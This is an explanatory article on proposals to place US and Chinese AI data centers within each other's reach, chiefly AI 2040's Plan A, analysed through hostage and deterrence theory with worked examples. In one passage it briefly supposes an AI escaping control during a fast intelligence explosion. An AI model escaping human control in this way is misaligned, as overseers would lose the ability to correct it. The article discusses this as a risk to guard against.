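# Hosting AI compute on rival territory as mutual deterrence against seizure

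## Why does it matter whose soil AI chips stand on?

Cross-hosting is a proposed safeguard for an international agreement on AI. Rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, would each keep some of their AI data centers where the other could take or destroy them, so that neither could break the agreement and keep all its machines. The fullest version so far is *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, both countries accept what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. The idea depends on the fact that advanced AI systems need very large physical installations, and whoever governs the land they stand on has power over them that no contract can remove.

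### AI data centers and compute

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses chips designed for AI calculations, along with their network, power supply and cooling. Developers use it to train a model, by adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model performs well, and then to run the model for customers and researchers. Compute is the capacity to do either. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a site's size in "H100-equivalents", based on the Nvidia H100, a widely sold AI chip.

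In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Larger sites have since overtaken it.

Compute is easier to count than most other inputs to AI. People can copy software in seconds and carry ideas across borders, but AI chips come from a few suppliers. The research group Epoch AI covers chips from just five companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) in its record of who owns compute. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacture. Epoch uses customs records to follow them from there.

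Large sites are also hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is conspicuous for its size and electricity use. Intelligence services can probably find one a tenth that size, but finding one with fewer than about a hundred chips may be very difficult. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's July 2026 survey found more than 60 giant AI data centers in operation or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100s. That equals only about 27% of deployed AI compute. The rest is presumably in smaller sites or in ones that Epoch has not catalogued, and an agreement would have to cover those too.

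Outsiders know fairly well how many AI chips exist, but smuggling leaves them much less sure where some of those chips went after the sale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 alone.

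### What a host state can do

A data center stands in one state, the host state, but may belong to companies from another, the owner state. Both states can claim legal authority over it. The host state can rely on the territorial principle of international law, which allows a state to regulate what happens within its borders. The owner state can rely on the nationality principle, which allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, though governments invoke it less often. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe both principles in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and warn that a government with a legal claim to a data center does not necessarily control it. Control depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

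The host country has physical access to the chips, so an owner who wants them back must persuade the host or fight it. The host's officials can enter and inspect the site or cut it off from the grid. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The host can also protect a site with reinforced buildings or air defenses, though Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones.

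Four different things can happen to a data center against its owner's will, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

| Act | How it happens | What becomes of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seizure | The host state takes over the site by decree, court order or police action | They survive, and the host has them |
| Armed seizure | Troops of the host or of another state occupy the site | They go to whoever holds the ground, if the fighting spares them |
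| Destruction | A state bombs or sabotages the site | Nobody has them |
| Remote disabling | Someone far away withholds a code or service that the chips need | They stay where they are but stop working, perhaps only for a time |

A state that seizes AI chips gains the compute its rival loses, whereas destroying or disabling them only deprives the rival. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, the strikes broke structures and interrupted power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage, but Iran gained no chips.

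Remote disabling can target software or hardware. In June 2026 Washington switched off an AI model of the American company Anthropic in three days. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) described the episode as a new investment risk for Canadian provinces that were counting on data centers. The order disabled only the model, so the chips could go on running something else. A stricter method would disable the chips themselves. Each chip would need a regular encrypted message, called a continue code, from a rival power, and would stop working when the messages stopped. Chips now in use have only limited security of this kind, and one estimate is that a version that could resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

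The acts can also combine. A host that seizes chips by decree gains little if they then stop working for lack of a code. But the host can profit from the site without keeping it running, since Brookings points out that chips like the H100 are small enough to carry off and smuggle.

### Where compute stands now

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in the European Union that year. China was second that May with 15%, according to Epoch AI's data.

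Epoch's newest estimate, published on October 27, 2026, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of newly acquired compute reportedly rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. The difference between the older figure of 15% for China and the new 10% doesn't show a decline, because the older estimate describes a sample of clusters at one date and the newer one follows shipments over several years. Both show a wide gap between the two countries. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

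A gap this large complicates any exchange. If each country placed compute equal to 5% of the world total within the other's reach, China would expose about half of its compute and the United States about a fourteenth.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

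Outside the United States, data centers often belong to companies from a country other than the host. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data center projects in 123 countries and recorded who operated each. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by investment. Chinese companies ran 8% of all projects, which made up 5% of the investment.

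These numbers are rough. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that were only planned. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, and they think they have undercounted Chinese operators. An operator also may not own the chips it runs. Even so, American companies clearly control a large part of the world's foreign-run compute, in places where other governments' police have jurisdiction. But only five countries in the dataset (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both American and Chinese operators.

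The same split exists in the rest of the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain but records only one activity on Swiss territory. In Vietnam the pattern is reversed, with one position linked to its companies and four to its territory. Liu and Turobov write that neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control.

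### Declared facilities and where to put them

If governments agree to limit AI, for instance by capping the size of training runs, each will want to know what the others' chips are doing. Inspectors cannot watch chips scattered across thousands of rooms, so the obvious remedy is to gather the chips in declared facilities, which are data centers that each party reports to the others and opens to monitoring.

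One article of a published draft treaty against superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would bring every set of linked chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly anyone would exceed that threshold by accident. The threshold also fits the treaty's limits on training. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, where the treaty's oversight of training begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where its ban begins. A small hidden cluster could therefore reach the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

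Data centers and chips could remain privately owned. Large data centers could stay where they are, monitored by the domestic government and an international agency. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips were present and see whether they were running permitted work or were switched off. The drafters mention that the arrangement would also make a state's chips easier for other states to destroy if it kept violating the treaty.

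That leaves open which country should hold the chips. Keeping them at home is simplest, because the data centers already exist there and new ones take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major AI data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 in Germany. The parties could instead put their chips in one shared site under joint supervision, but some country would still have to host it. A neutral country would keep the chips out of either rival's hands if it could resist pressure from both and neither could get troops there first. Or each power could keep its chips within its rival's reach, either on the rival's own soil (direct exchange) or in another country that the rival can easily reach (third-country hosting).

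The case for that last choice is that, under the others, a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips on its soil. If the United States and China each kept their declared facilities at home, inspectors might find everything in order until a new American government decided that the limits no longer suited it. That government could send the inspectors home and keep the chips, power plants and staff. It would then have most of the world's compute, ready to run at full speed the same day. China could protest, race with a much smaller stock of chips, or bomb the territory of a nuclear power. China could also leave in the same way with the chips it has. If the parties had put everything in one shared site, the host could take its partners' chips as well as keep its own.

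This is more alarming than an ordinary broken treaty because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would speed up an explosion about fivefold. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the group's plan, uses that figure to argue that a state or company secretly breaking such a deal might have superintelligence within a week. Forethought also allows that compute shortages might prevent an explosion altogether. Governments that could not rule one out would still have reason to worry about who could seize the chips.

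Placing AI chips within a rival's reach is meant to deter states from breaking an agreement or seizing each other's data centers, since a state that did either would expect to lose its own exposed ones. This is deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an act by threatening harm greater than the gain it would bring. The best-known case is mutual assured destruction, in which neither the United States nor Russia launches a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back with ruinous force. Some strategists hold that great powers can already threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects wherever they are. A data center outside its owner's borders would give the rival a target that it could take or destroy without attacking the owner's homeland.

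## What arrangement has been proposed?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project on July 9, 2026, describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In its scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. The deal also makes all AI research public and deliberately leaves each country's compute vulnerable to destruction by the other.

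The location of data centers is one safeguard within a much larger deal. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check compliance. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of giant sites. They then move nearly all chips into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect.

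After that, companies train stronger models in the early 2030s under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend roughly the rest of the decade learning how to make stronger AI safe. The stock of chips grows enormously throughout, and the argument for exposing data centers to a rival is based on that growth.

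### Which chips the threat covers

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, explained the problem in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He said that if companies are one year away from superintelligence in 2029, and the deal lasts until 2033 and then collapses, they will have far more chips and might be only a month away. A month leaves almost no time to notice that an AI is escaping control, and one company could reach superintelligence before anyone else knew. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, his co-author Thomas Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. That is close to the fivefold effect that Forethought used in its critique.

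A deal that let compute grow and then failed could leave the world in more danger than no deal. The proposal would therefore give each power the ability to destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal began.

The threat covers only those new data centers. Older chips also go into inspected sites, so each country declares nearly all its compute, but Kokotajlo describes no plan to put the older chips within a rival's reach. If the deal collapsed and both countries carried out the threat, each would still own roughly the compute it had in 2029, less whatever had worn out.

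The threat also doesn't cover chips that inspectors never find. Alexander estimates that these make up about 1.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1% of the compute useful for AI progress is outside large data centers. The authors expect that a secret project with so little compute would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

Tom Davidson of Forethought describes a broader scheme, in which the United States places nearly all its data centers within China's reach. The two schemes become more alike as total compute grows. Under the narrower one, if the old chips were still running, half of all compute would be at exposed sites once the total had doubled since the signing, and nine-tenths once it had risen tenfold. The threat would be weakest in the first years, when both countries still had most of their compute at home.

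Destroying the new chips would not fully restore the situation of 2029, because researchers would remember the algorithmic advances made since then. The proposal therefore favors holding back algorithmic research and letting compute grow. As Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, "you can't really uninvent algorithms", whereas troops can destroy a building full of chips. He also favors this approach because more compute would help the economy and let companies use safety methods that need, for example, ten times as much computing for the same result. He suspects, too, that new kinds of AI are riskier than bigger versions of the present kind.

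He does not think these reasons are decisive. Davidson proposes the reverse policy, which would stop new data centers and let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A like this, and Larsen would like someone to work one out and thinks it would be easier to enforce. The siting scheme would then have little effect, because there would be few new data centers to place within a rival's reach.

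Chip factories and robots come under a different arrangement. Auditors in the factories would check that every new chip goes to an inspected site. The participating countries would also monitor the robot workforce, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Astral Codex Ten adds that they would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them watch closely. The aims include preventing misuse of new technology, such as making biological weapons, and keeping the rivals' economies in balance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would rise about ninefold in ten years.

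Alexander describes these zones as places to monitor and mentions no right to destroy what is in them. A country that lost its new chips when the data centers were destroyed, but kept its factories, could start replacing the chips at once. Building data centers takes time, so the country would gain nothing for a while, but eventually both countries would be back where they were before the collapse, with no deal.

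### Why Mongolia and Canada

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could annex the American sites and the United States could annex the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their chips before troops arrive, so the other country cannot use them. Both countries would lose a lot of money and neither would gain compute, but few people would have to die.

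Many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and China could destroy them only by firing missiles at them. Kokotajlo thinks such a strike on a country's home territory could easily become a world war. He hopes that putting sites in a third country instead would give both governments a way to avoid one, though critics dispute this.

The proposal would also let each country shut off the other's chips. Each American chip would need continue codes from China to keep running, and each Chinese chip would need them from the United States. Either the hosting or the codes might be enough alone, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would use both, because different people had objected to each. Some said that the United States would never build its data centers in Mongolia. Others said that politicians would distrust a technical switch, which somebody might hack,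 and would prefer a site that soldiers could occupy.

The choice of countries is open. If Canadians refused, Kokotajlo would look for another host, and he expects several governments to be interested. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and may fear being left out. In return for land, it could ask for money, ownership of some of the data centers, or a way to see what they were doing. It would also gain the ability to destroy the chips. Kokotajlo considers this a huge concession to the host and expects long arguments about which governments should be able to destroy what. He wouldn't want North Korea to have that ability.

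Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that *AI 2040* treats Canada and Mongolia as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". Kokotajlo's remarks about what Mongolia could ask for answer part of this, but he leaves the terms to diplomats, and one of those terms is very awkward. If American troops came for the Chinese data centers, Canada would have to let them in or resist. Agreeing in advance to let them in would mean signing away control over part of its territory. Without that consent, the United States would be invading a neighbor and ally to enforce an agreement about AI. The loss of life would then depend on what the Canadian army did, not only on the staff's readiness to smash their chips.

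### When a power may act

Kokotajlo gives several examples of how the arrangement could break down. One country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore everyone's protests, or stop letting others see what its data centers were doing. A war might also begin over an unrelated issue, such as Taiwan. In the version Forethought describes, China would destroy the American data centers and stop sending codes if it detected a breach by the United States, and the United States would do the same if it caught China cheating.

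The main restraint is that a government that destroys its rival's new data centers must expect to lose its own. This loss grows as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. Kokotajlo wants it to be large. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should not be able to threaten each other's compute over a tariff, and that they should destroy it only to prevent something they fear even more. He accepts that the prospect of such a loss may also make a government hesitate when it ought to act, a weakness that Davidson criticizes.

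The United States and China would settle smaller disputes through ordinary bargaining. The AI Futures Project gives a hypothetical example set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while it works. The discovery could be worth a fortune, but it would undermine pre-release safety checks. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

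*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half an agreement, because each country would give the other the power to cripple its economy without first agreeing how to settle disputes. It compares the plan unfavorably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to keep the stronger side from winning just because it is stronger. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design. He thinks public research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments handled each dispute as it came.

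He may be right about that, but the omission weakens the plan as a deterrent, because a threat of punishment works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. In the 2031 example, neither president knows whether continual learning is serious enough for the other to send troops, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

### Three aims

Exposed chips can be used to prevent seizure and to punish a breach of the agreement. They also have a use after the agreement has failed, because destroying the new chips would undo the build-up it allowed.

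These aims have different requirements. To prevent seizure, each side must hold something the other values at least as much as the chips it could take. To punish a breach, the injured side must notice it and be willing to accept the consequences of responding. In both cases, the threat succeeds if nobody ever carries it out. Undoing the build-up, by contrast, requires actually destroying nearly all the new chips in both countries. If only one side lost its new data centers, the other could race ahead alone.

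Plan A is mostly about punishing a breach of the deal and undoing the build-up. Kokotajlo described the scheme to 80,000 Hours as a way to make things less terrible if the deal broke down and everyone began racing again. He is worried about a sudden intelligence explosion. The plan uses seizure to remove chips, and would make seizure easier than it is today by moving American data centers from the United States to a country bordering China.

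The plan would still give some protection against seizure. If Chinese troops entered the American sites in Mongolia, American troops could enter the Chinese sites in Canada, and any chips that staff in Mongolia had wrecked in time would be worthless to China. The continue codes would not stop China from using the remaining chips, because China would send those codes and could keep sending them after the capture. The codes would be more useful if Mongolia seized the site, since China could then stop the chips by withholding them. An American government worried about Chinese seizure would also want its own way to shut the chips off.

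Carrying out the threat would also hurt China more than the United States. Once the new data centers were gone, both countries would fall back on their old chips. If their shares of the world's compute in 2029 were similar to today's, the United States would regain a lead of about seven to one. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would sign partly because it was losing the race and a deal would give it a tie. China would give up that tie if it destroyed the American data centers.

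### Chips on the rival's own soil

Nobody seems to have published a full design for direct exchange, with rules about which chips to move, who would guard them and what would entitle the host to take them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a better-known deterrence proposal, in which each power would keep its chips on its own territory. It argues that any state making an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face sabotage by its rivals, a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. It also recommends that governments put AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Plan A uses distance for much the same purpose and adds an agreement to make the chips easy to reach.

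The two forms of cross-hosting can still be compared from what is known about them.

| | Direct exchange | Third-country hosting |
|---|---|---|
| How the rival reaches the chips | It sends police or officials to a site on its own soil | It sends troops across a border, unless the host cooperates |
| Warning for the owner | Perhaps none | Possibly some, if the troop movements are visible |
| Who else could easily take the chips | Hardly anyone | The host |
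| Governments that must agree | Two | At least three, and four in Plan A |

Direct exchange makes the threat simpler. China could seize American chips in Shanghai without invading anyone, perhaps with only a court order, and the United States would know that it could. Neither country would have to persuade a third government, such as Mongolia's or Canada's, to take part, or worry about what that government might do later.

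But the same ease makes seizure more tempting. The staff might have no time to wreck the chips if the police were already at the gate, and the host would have had years of physical access to study the hardware and plan a takeover. The owner could not send troops to defend the site without attacking the rival's homeland. The United States would also be sending advanced chips to a country where smugglers have already delivered several hundred thousand.

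The chips would probably survive a seizure, which is a serious defect for Plan A. If the deal collapsed and each government seized the data centers on its soil, the chips would change hands and the world would have as much compute as before. Both countries could then use the captured chips to race toward superintelligence, which Plan A is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo's scheme works only if the chips are broken, so it suits a site where the staff can see troops approaching.

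A government that mainly feared seizure might judge differently. It would care less about whether its chips survived than about whether its rival believed that seizing them would bring an immediate loss in return. Direct exchange makes that loss easy to inflict, because each government already controls the territory where the other's chips are.

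## How could holding each other's chips prevent seizure?

Rulers who distrusted each other used to secure their agreements with hostages. A king might send his daughter to live at an enemy's court, where she would suffer if he broke his word. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described the nuclear balance of terror between the United States and the Soviet Union as a vast exchange of hostages, in which each government could kill the other's people in reply to an attack. These hostages could stay at home, because a government that left its cities undefended put their inhabitants in the enemy's power as surely as if it had sent them abroad.

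A rival can destroy a data center, as it can a city, but it can also capture the data center and use it, which makes chips awkward hostages. Cross-hosting prevents seizure only if the host fears losing the chips it keeps on its rival's territory more than it wants to take the rival's chips.

### A substitute for trust

Companies can usually ask a court to enforce a contract. No court could make China or the United States return the other's chips, so a promise not to seize them needs some other backing. In Schelling's most extreme example, a kidnapper wants to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the prisoner has committed a crime, however, he can confess it to the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely let him go, because he could report that crime if the prisoner went to the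 police.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) models this idea as a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honor her trust or abuse it. He receives R if he honors it and a larger amount, T, if he abuses it. Expecting abuse, she refuses to trust him, although both would have done better if she had trusted him and he had honored her trust. Now suppose that he first hands over a hostage worth K to him, which he forfeits if he abuses her trust. Abuse then brings him only T − K, so he honors her trust if K is greater than T − R, his extra gain from abusing it, even if the hostage is worth nothing to her.

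Raub gives the everyday example of an employee whose employer pays for his training. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he leaves early, or he can buy a house near the office.

With data centers, each government both gives hostages and holds them. A more serious difference is that Raub's player forfeits his hostage automatically, whereas a government that loses its chips must choose to seize its rival's in return and may not. A host considering seizure would therefore discount the value of its own chips on the rival's territory by the chance that the rival won't retaliate.

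The threat must also come with a promise of restraint. Schelling points out that a threat of destruction may deter an enemy only if he expects to escape by complying. A host that expects to lose its own chips abroad whatever it does gains nothing by leaving its rival's chips alone. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars of international relations have concentrated on threats and neglected such assurances. Beijing would have to believe that Washington would take Chinese chips if Beijing seized American ones, and would otherwise leave them alone.

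### What makes a good hostage

Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the idea of hostages to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and developed the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He considers a supplier who must buy special equipment to serve one customer. If the customer cancels, the supplier cannot recover its full cost, so the supplier will charge more unless the customer offers a hostage, which is something valuable that the supplier keeps after a cancellation. In the simplest version of the model, the best hostage is worth as much to each party as the supplier would lose from a cancellation, so a cash deposit of that amount would work.

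Williamson then explains that a cash deposit may fail because a supplier who gets to keep it may provoke a cancellation, or use a technicality to claim that one has occurred. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and has to offer one as a hostage to show that he is a good risk. The king should offer "the ugly one", because the holder will be less tempted to find an excuse for keeping her. A hostage given only to show that the giver is a good risk should therefore be precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. If the hostage also has to compensate the injured party, it must be useful to the holder too.

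If the United States could use captured Chinese chips, it would recover part of what it had lost in China, but it would also have more reason to seize them. With data centers, that temptation matters more than the compensation. A host could present the seizure as law enforcement by accusing the owner of breaking the AI agreement and confiscating the chips as a penalty. Williamson suggests two protections against disputes over incomplete contracts, arbitrators who know the business and valuable assets at risk on both sides, but Plan A provides only the assets at risk.

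AI chips are also useful to almost anyone, unlike the equipment in Williamson's model. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, defines a specific asset as one worth much more inside a particular business relationship than outside it. His example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its factories in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors and could not have switched to other carmakers quickly or cheaply. An AI chip can switch from running one company's model to running another's in an afternoon. Unless the owner has taken precautions, a captured chip could be worth nearly as much to the captor as to the owner.

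The precautions have precedents in business. The economist Matthew Ellman cites evidence that traders sometimes choose technologies and contracts that would make them less productive if they stopped trading with each other, even when those choices leave them somewhat worse off while they continue. Schelling describes partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who have one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. The equivalent for a data center would be for the host to hold the chips and the owner to hold the codes that make them work.

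Another difficulty is that the holder cannot tell how much the giver values what it has handed over. Schelling's king may be unable to convince his enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike his daughter. A government could likewise send its oldest chips abroad and present them as a great sacrifice. An agreement could prevent the crudest version of this by measuring useful capacity instead of the number of chips, but it could not measure how much the government values them. Still, a government that planned to seize its rival's chips would be reluctant to put good chips of its own within the rival's reach, so its willingness to do so would be some evidence of its plans. Raub allows for such signals in a fuller version of his game.

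### When the threat is large enough

All this leads to a condition. A host has reason to leave its rival's chips alone if:

chance of retaliation × value of its own exposed chips + value of lost future cooperation > value it can capture

Suppose country A has 400 units of compute and keeps 100 of them in country B, while B has 100 units and keeps 40 in A. Suppose also that if B seizes A's chips, there is a 90% chance that A will take B's 40 units in return. B would then expect to lose 36 units if it seized A's chips.

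B's gain depends on how much of the site's value survives the seizure and is usable. If B can capture 30% of it, B gains 30 units and expects to lose 36, so the threat deters it. If B can capture 60%, it gains 60 and the threat fails. With these numbers, the threat works only while B can capture less than 36%. Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability, and in this example the same 140 exposed units are enough to deter seizure at a 30% capture rate but not at 60%.

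The calculation so far leaves out the value of future cooperation. At 60%, B would still hold back if it expected continued cooperation to be worth more than 24 units. Schelling thinks many agreements last only because cheating would spoil the chance of later ones. By breaking an AI agreement, B might lose its access to imported chips or its assurance that A will not race ahead. A could give B more to lose by making the agreement more profitable for B.

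A is much easier to deter. It could capture at most 40 units and would expect to lose 90 if B was equally likely to retaliate. The danger comes from the country with fewer chips, because it hosts more of its rival's chips than it exposes of its own.

A can remove B's incentive to seize the site by sending fewer chips. If B can capture 60% of the site's value, A needs to keep fewer than 60 units there. If B can capture all of it, the limit falls to 36. In that case, B could not remove the incentive by exposing more of its own chips, because even with all 100 units exposed, it would expect to lose only 90 and gain 100.

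If both countries expose the same amount and future cooperation is worth nothing, the threat deters a host whenever the chance of retaliation is greater than the share of the seized chips' value it can capture. A host that could capture half the value would hold back if it thought retaliation more likely than not, while one that could capture nearly all of it would hold back only if it thought retaliation almost certain.

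### Relative strength and unequal stakes

B may care more about how far it is behind A than about how many chips it has, which changes the result, sometimes substantially. The table continues the invented example and assumes that both countries capture the same share of each other's chips.

| What happens | A's units | B's units | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody seizes anything | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 |
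| B seizes, everything survives, A does not retaliate | 300 | 200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Both seize, everything survives | 340 | 160 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Both seize, 30% survives | 312 | 90 | 3.5 to 1 |
| All exposed chips are destroyed | 300 | 60 | 5 to 1 |

If both countries seize each other's chips and the chips survive, B gains 60 units and cuts A's lead almost in half. A's threat to retaliate then does little to deter B, even if A is certain to carry it out. If the chips are destroyed, B loses two-fifths of its compute while A loses only a quarter, and B falls further behind.

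In the intermediate case, where 30% of the captured chips survive, B ends up with fewer chips than it started with, which is why the threat seemed sufficient before. But A loses far more, and its lead shrinks from 4 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. A government that counted only its own chips would hold back, but one that compared itself with its rival might seize. For B to fall further behind A as well as lose chips, less than one-sixth of the captured chips would have to survive.

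Equal exposure removes most of this problem. Suppose again that the United States and China, with their present shares of the world's compute, each put 5% of the world total within the other's reach. If each seized the other's chips and all of them survived, the two countries would have swapped equal amounts of compute, and the American lead would stay at about seven to one. If all the chips were destroyed, the lead would rise to about thirteen to one. A mutual seizure could not improve China's position, and any damage to the chips would worsen it. China would gain only if the United States failed to respond, in which case the American lead would fall to about 4.5 to 1.

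Counting chips also doesn't measure how much each country depends on them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that China's economy will depend less on AI chips than America's. China could then gain an advantage by crippling everyone's compute, including its own. The precautions that make captured chips useless would not remove this motive, because China would not need to capture any working chips.

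The same objection applies in reverse if China comes to depend on AI more than the United States does. Two countries could expose equal amounts of compute and still have very unequal stakes. The stakes could also shift after the countries sign, for example if one automated its factories and the other did not. An agreement could adjust the amounts at risk every few years, but the governments would have to agree on whose economy would suffer more, and each would have a reason to misstate this.

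### What a captured data center is worth

The captured share has so far been an assumption. At a real site, it would depend largely on choices the owner made before the seizure, starting with how much the staff could destroy in the time they had.

Destroying the chips at a large site could take hours. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 12,500 servers. If 50 people could each wreck one server a minute, they would need a little over four hours. Only the staff of a third-country site might have that much warning. The staff would also need permission to destroy several billion dollars' worth of equipment, and the damage could not be undone if the order was a mistake.

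Wiping the machines is quicker, but it removes only the owner's models and data and leaves the chips working. A captor with its own AI models could load them and use the chips. Wiping therefore matters most when the captor wants the owner's secrets.

Model weights make particularly poor hostages. The owner can keep a copy at home and go on using the model after losing the site, while the captor gains a model that may have cost far more to develop than the machines it runs on. Encryption helps protect the weights while they are in storage and the keys are in the owner's country. But running the model requires decrypted weights, which gives a host with physical access and enough skill a chance to steal them. An owner would be wise to keep its most secret models at home and use exposed sites for work that it would miss but that a rival could learn little from.

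The owner can also lock the chips. It would need its own codes to do this, since Plan A's continue codes come from the rival. If such a lock held, the chips would be close to Williamson's ideal hostage, because they would be as valuable as ever to the owner and almost worthless to the host. Locking the chips also has an advantage over destroying them, because the owner can restart them if the host gives them back. The host could then offer to return the chips as part of a settlement, and the owner would lose a day's work in a false alarm instead of a data center.

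The main uncertainty is how long the lock would hold. If engineers could break it in a week, the captured share would be nearly as high as with no lock. If they needed two years, much of the seized hardware would be obsolete by the time they could use it.

The captor then has to keep the site running, which means replacing chips and power supplies as they fail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, which could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. The same dependence would help China run a captured American site, since it could get many of the spare parts at home. It would have more trouble replacing the AI chips, because Taiwan makes most of them. American engineers who took over a Chinese site might need parts from China.

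A host can power chips it seizes on its own soil more easily than an invader can power chips it captures in a third country. The host's site is already on its grid, and its own companies may supply the cooling water. An invader would need the third country's power stations to keep supplying the site. It could instead take the chips home, but it would then need an empty building with enough power and cooling, and months might pass before the chips did any useful work.

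These factors vary a lot between sites, but most of them shift the value a seizer could capture in the same direction. A host might capture nearly all of the hardware's value if it took an unlocked data center by decree, with the power on and the local technicians still at work, while an army that arrived after several hours' warning at a site with locked chips might capture very little.

### Aging chips and the end of the agreement

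Chips held as hostages lose value over time, because each new generation makes older ones less useful and some wear out. If both countries' chips lose value at the same rate, the balance survives for a while. In the invented example with a 30% capture rate, if the chips had lost half their value, B would stand to gain 15 units and lose 18. The threat would still deter B, but by a smaller margin.

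Deterrence weakens if only one country replaces its chips. If A kept its site in B up to date while B let its site in A lose half its value, B could still gain 30 units by seizing A's site but would expect to lose only 18. B would have removed most of A's hold over it just by sending new equipment slowly, without breaking any rule. An agreement could prevent this by setting each country's exposure as a share of its current compute.

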